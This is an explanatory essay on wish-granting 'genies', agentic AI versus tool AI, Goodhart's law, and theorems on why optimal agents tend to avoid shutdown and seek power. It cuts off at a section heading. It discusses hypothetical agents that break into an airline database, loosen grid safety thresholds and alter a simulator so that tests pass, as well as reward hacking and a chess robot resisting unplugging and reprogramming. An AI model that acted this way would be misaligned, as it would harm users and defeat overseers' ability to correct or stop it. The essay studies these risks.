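# Wish-Granting Genies and Tool AI: The Case Against Delegating to Powerful Agents and for Amplifying Human Thinking

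## What do "genie", "agent" and "tool" mean when people talk about AI?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that produces information or options and leaves the decision and the action to a person. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal someone has given it. Writers on AI risk often compare such agents to the genie of folklore, a powerful servant that carries out a command by whatever means it finds, whether or not the result is what the person wanted. Some conclude that people should not give open-ended goals to powerful machines, and should build AI that helps people think. Their critics answer that tools are less safe than they look, or too limited to compete. The vocabulary of this dispute developed over more than sixty years, and writers have not always used its terms in the same way.

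### One trip, planned twice

Suppose a woman wants a week in Lisbon in March for under £900. She gives the request to a tool, which searches flights and hotels and shows her a dozen combinations with prices and travel times. She sees that the flight in the cheapest one lands at one in the morning, so she chooses another and books it herself. Now suppose she gives the same request to an agent that has her card details and can use her browser. The agent runs the same search, picks a combination and pays for it, and she learns which one it picked when the confirmations arrive.

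The work has four steps, and the two arrangements divide them differently.

| Step | In this case | With a tool | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A week in Lisbon, under £900 | Person | Person |
| Generating options | Finding flights and hotels that fit | System | System |
| Choosing | Settling on one combination | Person | System |
| Executing | Booking and paying | Person | System |

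Delegation means giving a system a goal and letting it choose how to reach it, so the third row matters more than the fourth. If the woman picks a flight and lets software press the "buy" button, she has delegated very little.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A tool that shows twelve combinations out of several thousand has already done some of the choosing, and an agent that stops for approval before paying returns that choice to the user. New choices also arise while an agent carries out a task. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that finds a flight sold out, breaks into the airline's booking database and forces a reservation. The traveller never saw that option listed, because the agent came to it only after the obvious route had failed. An agent on a long task repeats the last three steps many times, mostly out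 of the user's sight.

The same model can be used as a tool or as an agent. Schneier and Raghavan explain that the difference lies in the harness (also called a scaffold), the ordinary software around the model that controls when it runs and whether it can access a browser, a command line or a bank account. "Tool" and "agent" therefore describe the whole system rather than the model alone.

### Objectives and proxies

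Both versions of the travel system contain an optimiser, a process that searches many possibilities for the one that scores highest on some measure, called the objective. For the Lisbon trip, the objective might be a low total price, so the optimiser would look for the cheapest plan that satisfies the request.

Price is a proxy, a measure that captures only part of what the traveller wants. She also wants to sleep, to avoid two changes of plane, and to avoid fake hotel listings. She did not mention these things, and any list she gave would have left others out. A search that optimizes strongly for low prices will tend to find plans that are cheap because they are bad in some way it doesn't measure. Economists and AI researchers know the general version of this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The woman can notice such problems when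 she reads the tool's list, whereas the agent makes a non-refundable booking before she can check the plan.

Some proxies are much harder to spot than price. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) models a genie whose training rewards it for the wisher's belief that the wish came true. This corresponds to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which developers adjust a system towards answers that people rate highly. The genie cannot observe success, so approval serves as the proxy, and training pushes the genie towards leaving the wisher more satisfied than the facts warrant. This proxy can affect a tool as well as an agent. If training has shaped a list of options to please the reader, letting the reader choose protects them less than the table suggests.

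### From the monkey's paw to Google Maps

The comparison between automation and wish-granting goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. He granted that people might eventually work out how such a machine reached its moves, but perhaps long after it had finished.

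Wiener worried as much about timing as about purpose. To stop a machine in time, an operator needs an off switch and has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because the brain gets no signal about the position of the limbs. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it to maximize output, as a proxy for profit, and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

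Wiener cited "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener's third example, the fisherman's genie from the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well because the danger comes from the genie's vow to kill the fisherman, not from taking a wish literally.

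Wiener's warning applies to machines that people can't interrupt, a condition that later retellings tend to drop. He wrote that when people use a machine too fast or too irrevocable for them to interrupt, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". If the machine is slow and its owner is attentive, a badly chosen objective wastes only a few crates of bottles before the owner stops it. Much of the later argument about powerful AI is about whether people could still interrupt a system much more capable than they are. Wiener was pessimistic, observing that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence does not go with complete subservience.

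Two months before Wiener's article appeared, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a different relationship with the machine in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He foresaw a partnership in which people would set the goals and criteria and evaluate the results, which leaves them in charge of the first and third steps of the split. The engineer Douglas Engelbart followed in 1962 with *Augmenting Human Intellect*. Their work began the tradition of intelligence augmentation, the use of technology to make people better at thinking instead of having machines think for them. Licklider wanted computers to help formulate problems as well as solve them, and to help people control complex situations without rigid, pre-written programs. He did not list protection from dangerous machines among his main aims, and augmentation became a safety proposal only later.

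In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, sorted genies into three kinds. Some can safely be told "do what I should wish for". Others are not safe for any wish, which Yudkowsky illustrated with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. The rest are too weak or too stupid to matter. Yudkowsky goes further than Wiener by arguing that more careful wording will not make a wish safe, because a powerful genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by the same standards as the wisher.

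The idea of AI as a tool entered the debate in May 2011, during a phone call about whether the Singularity Institute's work was useful. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was questioning Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that ideas like "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky and Tallinn's (2011) record of the call and the emails that followed contains most of the later argument in brief. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions should not simply report them. He wrote out a two-line program that would predict the results of a hypothetical action and then print the prediction. He compared it to Google Maps, which gives directions but does not drive the car.

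Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone could simply connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next move and carries out the answer. A few lines of code would shift two of the four steps, choosing and executing, from the person to the machine. The harnesses of 2026 come close to what Tallinn described.

In 2011 the two men were still calling the idea "Oracle AI". The name "Tool AI" appeared on 11 May 2012, in Karnofsky's long public critique of the Singularity Institute, and LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place, credits him with coining it. The critique, in a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, defines tool and agent by their instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The agent then executes that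 action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. Karnofsky held that a general AI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Five days later Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argued that Karnofsky had moved the difficulty into the summary, since people would judge a complicated plan almost entirely by the tool's description of it.

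### Bostrom's four types

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into a single classification of four types of system, which he called castes.

| Type | What it does | Who chooses and executes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Person |
| Genie | Carries out one high-level command, then waits for another | System, one command at a time |
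| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate, perhaps over a very long period | System, indefinitely |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, without a design that aims it at goals | Usually a person |

Bostrom defines a genie as a system that receives a command, carries it out and then pauses. Such a system need not be literal-minded, and Bostrom recommended that anyone building one make it follow the intention behind a command, as a very good butler would. In the popular sense, a genie is any system that grants wishes to the wisher's regret, whether or not it pauses. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) use the word this way in *AIs as Modern Genies*, and count King Midas's golden touch and the golem of Prague as genie stories. Their earlier essay described two ways a genie can go wrong. One kind of system takes the words literally and misses the point, like an agent that is asked for coffee and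 buys a coffee plantation. Another does exactly what the user meant but causes harm in the process, like the agent that breaks into the airline's database.

A machine can be a genie in either sense without being one in the other. Take the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. It is an extreme example of a genie in the popular sense, but by Bostrom's definitions it is closer to a sovereign, because it pursues an open-ended goal without stopping to wait for the next order. An article in Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle, and classed the custom versions that OpenAI released in November 2023, which users could link to actions, as genies. That is reasonable by Bostrom's definition, whether or not those products did what their users meant.

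Bostrom did not think the pause made a genie much safer. A command to stop works if the failure is mild, but if carrying out the earlier order has become the system's final goal, the system would disregard the new command. He also pointed out that the types can imitate one another. An oracle asked how to get something done could supply step-by-step instructions or even the source code for a genie. He thought the real difference lay in the precautions each type allows. Builders can seal an oracle off from the world almost completely, but not a sovereign.

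Oracle and tool look nearly identical in the last column of the table, yet Karnofsky insisted on keeping them apart. The oracles that others discussed were confined agents with their own goals, whereas his tool had no goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a post from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests two separate scales that help show the difference. Oversight is how much continuing say people have in what the system does, and goal-directedness is how far the system acts on a set of preferences. The four-step split measures only oversight, so it would not distinguish between two systems that both give a traveller a list of flights, even if one had compiled its list to bring about a particular choice.

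### Two claims in dispute

The case for tools over agents rests on two claims. The first is that delegating to powerful optimisers is inherently dangerous, which is a much stronger claim than that today's agents are badly made. It implies that any gap between the objective and what people want does more harm as the optimiser becomes more capable, and that better engineering can at most postpone the harm. Someone could accept everything in Wiener's article and still reject this claim because they think people can build agents that understand what their users mean, or that stay easy to interrupt.

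The other claim is that amplifying people is a workable alternative. It works only if people will use systems that leave decisions to them, which means those systems must offer enough of what agents offer. The systems must also remain tools once someone has a reason to attach a master program. Either claim could be true without the other. Delegation might be as dangerous as the genie stories suggest even if competition makes tools an unworkable substitute, and augmentation might be well worth having even if agents turn out to be safe.

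## Why can a reasonable wish produce a disaster?

If delegating to a powerful optimiser is inherently dangerous, the danger should appear even when the request is sensible. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an example of such a request. Someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building and wants to get their elderly mother out. They cannot go in after her and nobody is close enough to hear a shout, but they have an Outcome Pump.

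### The Outcome Pump

The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and chooses heads, the coin lands heads, because the machine resets time whenever it lands tails. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, a setting that Yudkowsky calls the future function. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, the odds on a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump has no mind, takes no instructions in English and cannot break the laws of physics. If the chosen outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before producing it.

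The user therefore has to turn the wish into something the pump's scanners can measure. They hold up a photo of their mother's head and shoulders, and the scanners pick out the rest of her body. The user then sets the pump so that a reset is less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre.

The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, the pump almost always resets that history. But a flaming beam kills the user before they can reach the button. The button was a proxy for regret, and a dead user leaves it unpressed just as a content one would, so it doesn't trigger a reset.

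Suppose the user had foreseen the explosion and ruled out any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. The mother might then fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky imagines adding clauses to the wish to exclude crumbling walls (which would leave the building without boundaries) and a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire has died down. The user adds each clause after looking ahead, seeing her dead and objecting. To write down all those objections in advance, the user would need a table of their judgments on every possible course of events. Keeping her alive would not be enough, because the user also cares whether she is burned or traumatised. The user would accept the family dog's death if it meant rescuing her, but probably not a stranger's.

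"Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because people imagine a human rescuer, who would never consider blowing up the building to do it. The pump does not rule that out. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie with that morality would not need a wish, and a weak or stupid genie could not have caused the explosion.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a failed prediction that machines would not understand human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex those values are, meaning how long a complete description of them would have to be, and that the pump is not an AI. Whether a system that understands a wish will act on it is a separate dispute.

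Commenters under the essay have argued over whether the pump would blow up the building. The pump can only change the probabilities of events that were already possible, and those include ordinary rescues. Suppose the chance that a firefighter arrives in time is one in 100, and the chance that the gas main throws the mother clear is one in a million. A pump set only to "mother outside" would produce the firefighter 10,000 times as often as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the future function favours the extra distance by a factor of more than 10,000. The disaster therefore requires both a wish that leaves something out and a weighting strong enough to overcome the low probability of a strange result.

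### From Goodhart's law to a small budget

Economists met the same combination in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, sets out four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

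- **Regressional:** the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the two go together, but changing the proxy does nothing for the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone else exploits the proxy for their own ends.

The burning building is an extremal case. In ordinary fires, people farther from the building are safer, but that pattern comes from people who walked out or were helped out.

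In a simple example, a person has ten units to divide between savings, x, and the quality of a service, y, so x + y = 10. The true value to them is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. An optimiser is scored on x alone.

| Savings, service (x, y) | Score | True value | Change in true value per extra unit of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | 2.77 | +0.38 |
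| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 | −0.89 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 | −9.90 |

Moving a small amount from service to savings adds 1/x to the true value per unit moved and subtracts 1/y. At (2, 8) savings are scarce and service is plentiful, so the move benefits the person even though the score ignores service. At (5, 5) the gain and the loss cancel out. After that, service is scarcer, and the optimiser keeps converting it into savings at a growing net loss per unit. The last step in the table adds 0.9 to the score and subtracts 2.21 from the true value. As x approaches 10, the true value falls without limit.

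Mild optimisation helps here because the easiest ways to raise the score are also real improvements. Strong optimisation uses those up and then makes changes that raise the score only by damaging things the score leaves out. An optimiser too weak to get past (5, 5) would look perfectly aligned with the person's interests, but its good record would be no evidence of what a stronger one would do with the same objective.

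Language models can show a similar pattern in training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared scoring models that were wrong in different places. When a scorer ranked the best answers in reverse, results looked acceptable while the language model stayed close to its starting point, then collapsed as training moved it further away. Training with a scorer that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly soon came close to the best achievable result. A strong search concentrates on the options that look best, so scoring errors among those options do the most harm.

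*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured a real case in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out problems fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 problems, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only four right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers were about 86 words longer and contained more citations and legalese. Accuracy fell across the three checkpoints with no early improvement, so a bad proxy can do damage before optimisation becomes extreme.

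### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

The savings example might work only because of the numbers in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when the same thing must happen for any incomplete objective. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so once everything is in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world in ways that raise its score, and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

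They proved that, under two conditions, the person's welfare ends up below any level one chooses, wherever the world starts and whichever attributes the objective mentions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough that things get very bad before it reaches its minimum.

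The proof starts with any chosen level of true value. Among the possible states that are at least that good for the person, one has the highest score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly, which doesn't reduce the score, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. The new state scores higher than every state that meets the chosen level, so it must fall below that level. The same argument works for every level, however low, as long as the omitted attribute can still fall, and it doesn't depend on how the robot searches.

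Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but build an objective from the first two because the others are harder to measure. The system starts from a chronological or random feed, where diversity and well-being are high. As it optimises, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Total value ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

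### When a bad proxy does limited harm

The theorem depends on assumptions that can fail. Suppose the person in the savings example valued 2x + y, with no diminishing returns. Every unit moved from service to savings would then be a net gain, and scoring x alone would give the best result. If they valued x + 2y instead, every unit moved would be a net loss, and the same score would do harm from the start. A proxy that is useful at first becomes harmful when the things it leaves out grow more valuable, relative to what it measures, as they run short. The theorem assumes this happens, which is plausible because food, sleep, clean air and many other things do become more valuable as they run short.

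Losses can also be limited. If a contract prevents service from falling below 3, the optimiser stops at (7, 3), where the true value is 3.04, up from 2.77 at the start. With a minimum of 2, the true value ends where it started, and with a minimum of 1, it ends lower. The loss in the recommendation example is also limited by the example's own formulas. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, where an even split would give 20. The resulting feed is poor, but the theorem's description of value as arbitrarily low overstates the harm to its readers. A catastrophe requires an optimiser that can reduce something vital, such as habitable land, almost to nothing.

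Some proxies stay useful however hard anyone optimises them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. The scorer still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the top-scoring answer out of a thousand does no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also acknowledges that Goodhart's law does not make every proxy harmful, or make stronger optimisation always worse.

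The outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the proxy as the goal plus an error. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher proxy scores also selects for ever better results. They call this the benign case. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and the goal has twice the variance, each extra point of score corresponds to about two-thirds of a point of real improvement, even at the extremes.

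The outcome changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good result. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors also tend to accompany poor results, and there the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also found that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. This is hard to act on because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, people in real settings can observe neither the goal nor the error directly, so they may not know which case they are in.

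### Is every wish unsafe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved something close to Yudkowsky's point about patches. They studied objectives that depend only on outcomes and are set before the agent learns about its environment. For a very capable agent, such an objective is safe only if it contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum is higher when safe outcomes are rarer. It is also higher when any given outcome is more likely to turn out to be unattainable, because the objective then has to rank alternatives as well.

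Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and is scored on keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both moves once it had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a patch can prevent any particular failure, but they see the difficulty as the number of failures nobody has thought of.

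The amount of information that Marklund and colleagues' formula requires depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose that safety requires a value of 0.5 on their scale, that optimising an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, and that even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. They get prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of any other, although people often judge new situations by their resemblance to old ones. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future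 work. The result makes Yudkowsky's claim precise but doesn't settle how large a safe wish would have to be.

They also proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information about what people want is enough for some objective to do better than an uninformed policy, as long as the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. In the savings example, that means stopping near (5, 5). The proof shows that a good stopping point exists, but someone who knows only the score cannot tell when they have reached it.

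Even a request as modest as filling one cauldron with water, a much smaller job than running a grid, can become open-ended when an agent is told to maximise its expected score. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates this with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water earns nothing. But maximising the expected score means maximising the probability that the cauldron is full. At 99.9%, fetching another bucket in case there is a leak still raises that probability slightly, so the broom has no reason to stop while it has spare resources.

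Yudkowsky later took a less absolute position than he had in his essay. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on an alignment wiki to which he contributed, describes systems that carry out a series of orders, each of which can be completed with limited effort. Describing a safe way to cure cancer might be simpler than describing everything people value, and the system could ask its user about unclear cases before and during the task. The page suggests that this could reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It lists designing a system that does not try too hard as an open problem, so a narrow task helps only if someone can also build a machine that stops once the task is done.

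In the comments on that page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether safety requires anything close to a full account of human values. He argued that a system able to carry out complicated orders should also be able to predict, without a subtle grasp of ethics, that its user would not order their own death. Most of its other mistakes about people's wishes would be regrettable but temporary. Yudkowsky replied that a search for plans the user would approve could find a plan that kills the user and that they approve by mistake.

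Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about where the mistakes come from. Random misunderstandings of a user would rarely add up to a lethal plan, but a strong search selects for whichever misunderstandings improve its score. Christiano thought a well-designed system would never optimise its plans against its own model of what people object to. If he is right, the system would need far less than a complete morality. The formal results support a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky's original one, which is that a fixed wish is dangerous when it omits something that becomes precious as it runs short and a powerful system pursues the wish without limit. Even a short errand can meet these conditions if the machine treats it as a quantity to maximise.

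The person can also change the wish while the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot can reliably improve things if its objective contains the attributes that matter most at the moment and the person revises the list as circumstances change. In the savings example, the person would score the optimiser on savings while savings are scarce, then stop it at (5, 5). The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Wiener worried in 1960 that machines would act too fast for that. If the robot might waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

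Developers of language models already revise proxies in this way by retraining their scoring models on fresh human feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the divergence between score and quality, but that each round brings a smaller gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution also requires that the robot not interfere when the person tries to change its objective or turn it off, and their model simply assumes that it won't.

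## Why would an AI resist being stopped or seek more power?

A machine can have a reason to block its off switch even if nobody built it to value its own survival. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, for example, favours futures in which nobody presses its Regret Button, including those in which the user is dead. An agent pursues instrumental goals because they help it reach almost any other goal. The usual examples are staying on, gaining resources and keeping its present goals.

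### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems will protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that unless its designers are very careful, a robot built only to play chess will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

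The reasoning assumes only that the robot picks whatever actions lead to the most wins. Suppose it wins six chess games in ten and could play ten more if its owner didn't unplug it. Staying on would gain it about six wins, so any way of preventing the shutdown that loses it fewer than six raises its total. More computing power would let it search further ahead, so other people's machines would be useful to it. If the owner reprogrammed it to play checkers, it would never win another chess game, which is as bad by its current goal as being unplugged. This is a problem for anyone who plans to start with a rough objective and correct it later, because the robot has as much reason to resist a correction as to resist sabotage.

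Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to include retaliating even when doing so hurts it, to deter others from harming it.

Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The chess robot has nothing to weigh against winning. Omohundro's argument is therefore most convincing for agents whose objectives omit most of what people value, which is also what made a fixed wish dangerous. The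 argument also requires a goal that extends into the future, because a robot scored on a single game gains nothing by staying on after checkmate.

### Counting the endings

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the claim about "almost any goal" mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. The current state and the agent's action alone determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

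Suppose an agent can either turn itself off for good or stay on and reach any of N endings, where it then stays. It cares only about where it ends up, and the reward for each ending, including "off", is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the N + 1 endings is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice with probability N/(N + 1), which is 3/4 for N = 3 and 99% for N = 99. The agent usually stays on because most of the endings require it, even though it gets no reward for survival itself.

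The same counting also works in situations with nothing like a shutdown. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal introduction to the theorems, applies it to noughts and crosses, with a random reward assigned to each final board. In one position, a single move keeps five final boards within reach, while every other move ends the game at once. The move that continues the game has a 50% chance of being best, and each of the others has a 10% chance.

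Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, and E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is off gets 1/2 on average. A far-sighted agent that can choose among three endings gets 3/4, the average of the highest of three such draws. Seeking power in this sense means moving to states from which an agent could achieve more goals, and it need not involve any wish to dominate people.

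The general theorems don't require independent rewards. They start with any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0:

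| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues proved that when one branch of an environment contains a relabelled copy of another, plus extra options, the larger branch is best in more cases than the smaller one, under certain conditions on how the branches connect.

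The size of the effect depends on how one models the situation. In another of Turner's examples, an agent can eat candy now or wait and choose later between chocolate and a hug. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to do either, while a far-sighted one waits under two-thirds of reward functions. Turner also built a case with skewed rewards in which the route with fewer options is best about 91% of the time.

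The 99% figure also depends on treating everything that could happen after a shutdown as the same outcome. A cleaning robot could be switched off with the house clean or dirty, and its reward might depend on which. With N endings available by staying on and M distinct "off" endings, the chance that staying on is best falls to N/(N + M), which is only one half when N and M are both 3.

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising their average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They only conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad emphasises this gap, because an argument that AI threatens human extinction or permanent loss of control needs far more than a tendency to avoid shutdown. The case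 against delegation needs less, because an incentive to prevent interruption is already a serious problem if people rely on being able to interrupt a powerful agent.

### Do trained systems behave like optimal ones?

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose that for every setting that favours shutdown, there are n rearranged settings that favour staying on, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown. The result applies to maximisers and to agents that pick at random among all good-enough outcomes, but not to an agent that does the same thing whatever its settings.

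Turner and Tadepalli tested the idea, on paper, against the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one who stays, so most reward functions over final screens favour leaving. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to get out of the room under any reward based on the items it collected. A better explorer can get out, so changing the reward can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can teach many different tasks. If they are right, a weak system's failure to resist shutdown is poor evidence about a stronger one, because the weak system may be unable to find a way to resist.

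Designers, however, do not pick objectives by shuffling rewards, whereas the theorems count every shuffle equally, including thousands that no company would use. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it might still be hard to specify objectives that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that the difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed". He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that assuming little about the designers supports only a few tendencies, namely preserving options and current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

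Gallow's list is short, but an agent with the first two tendencies on it would resist both shutdown and retraining. The use of proxies also provides an argument of the kind Thorstad asks for. Designers usually settle for proxies, and an agent scored on an ordinary one, such as sales or tests passed, earns no credit for letting someone turn it off. A strong optimiser would therefore plausibly avoid shutdown by default, though designers can try to change that. For example, they can try to make a machine unsure of what its user wants, so that it has a reason to accept a shutdown, as in the off-switch game.

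In May 2023 Turner added a more fundamental criticism of his own work to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network. The resulting system may behave in ways that earned reward without representing reward as a goal, much as a person can keep a habit after forgetting what it was for. Turner recommended the later work with Tadepalli as more realistic.

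To connect reward to goals in that later work, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that highly capable agents may end up pursuing goals represented inside the network, and that different rewards would produce different internal goals. The counting argument would then apply to those goals. They label this step as speculation. The theorems are good evidence about what long-range goals tend to imply, but they don't show that training produces systems with such goals.

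Thorstad also objects that these arguments describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but modelled as a simple reward-collector that doesn't understand why it shouldn't. Existing systems reproduce many human moral judgments. Thorstad accepts that understanding morality doesn't guarantee acting on it, but he thinks anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain why a system's moral motivation would be so poor.

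### Taking control of the reward

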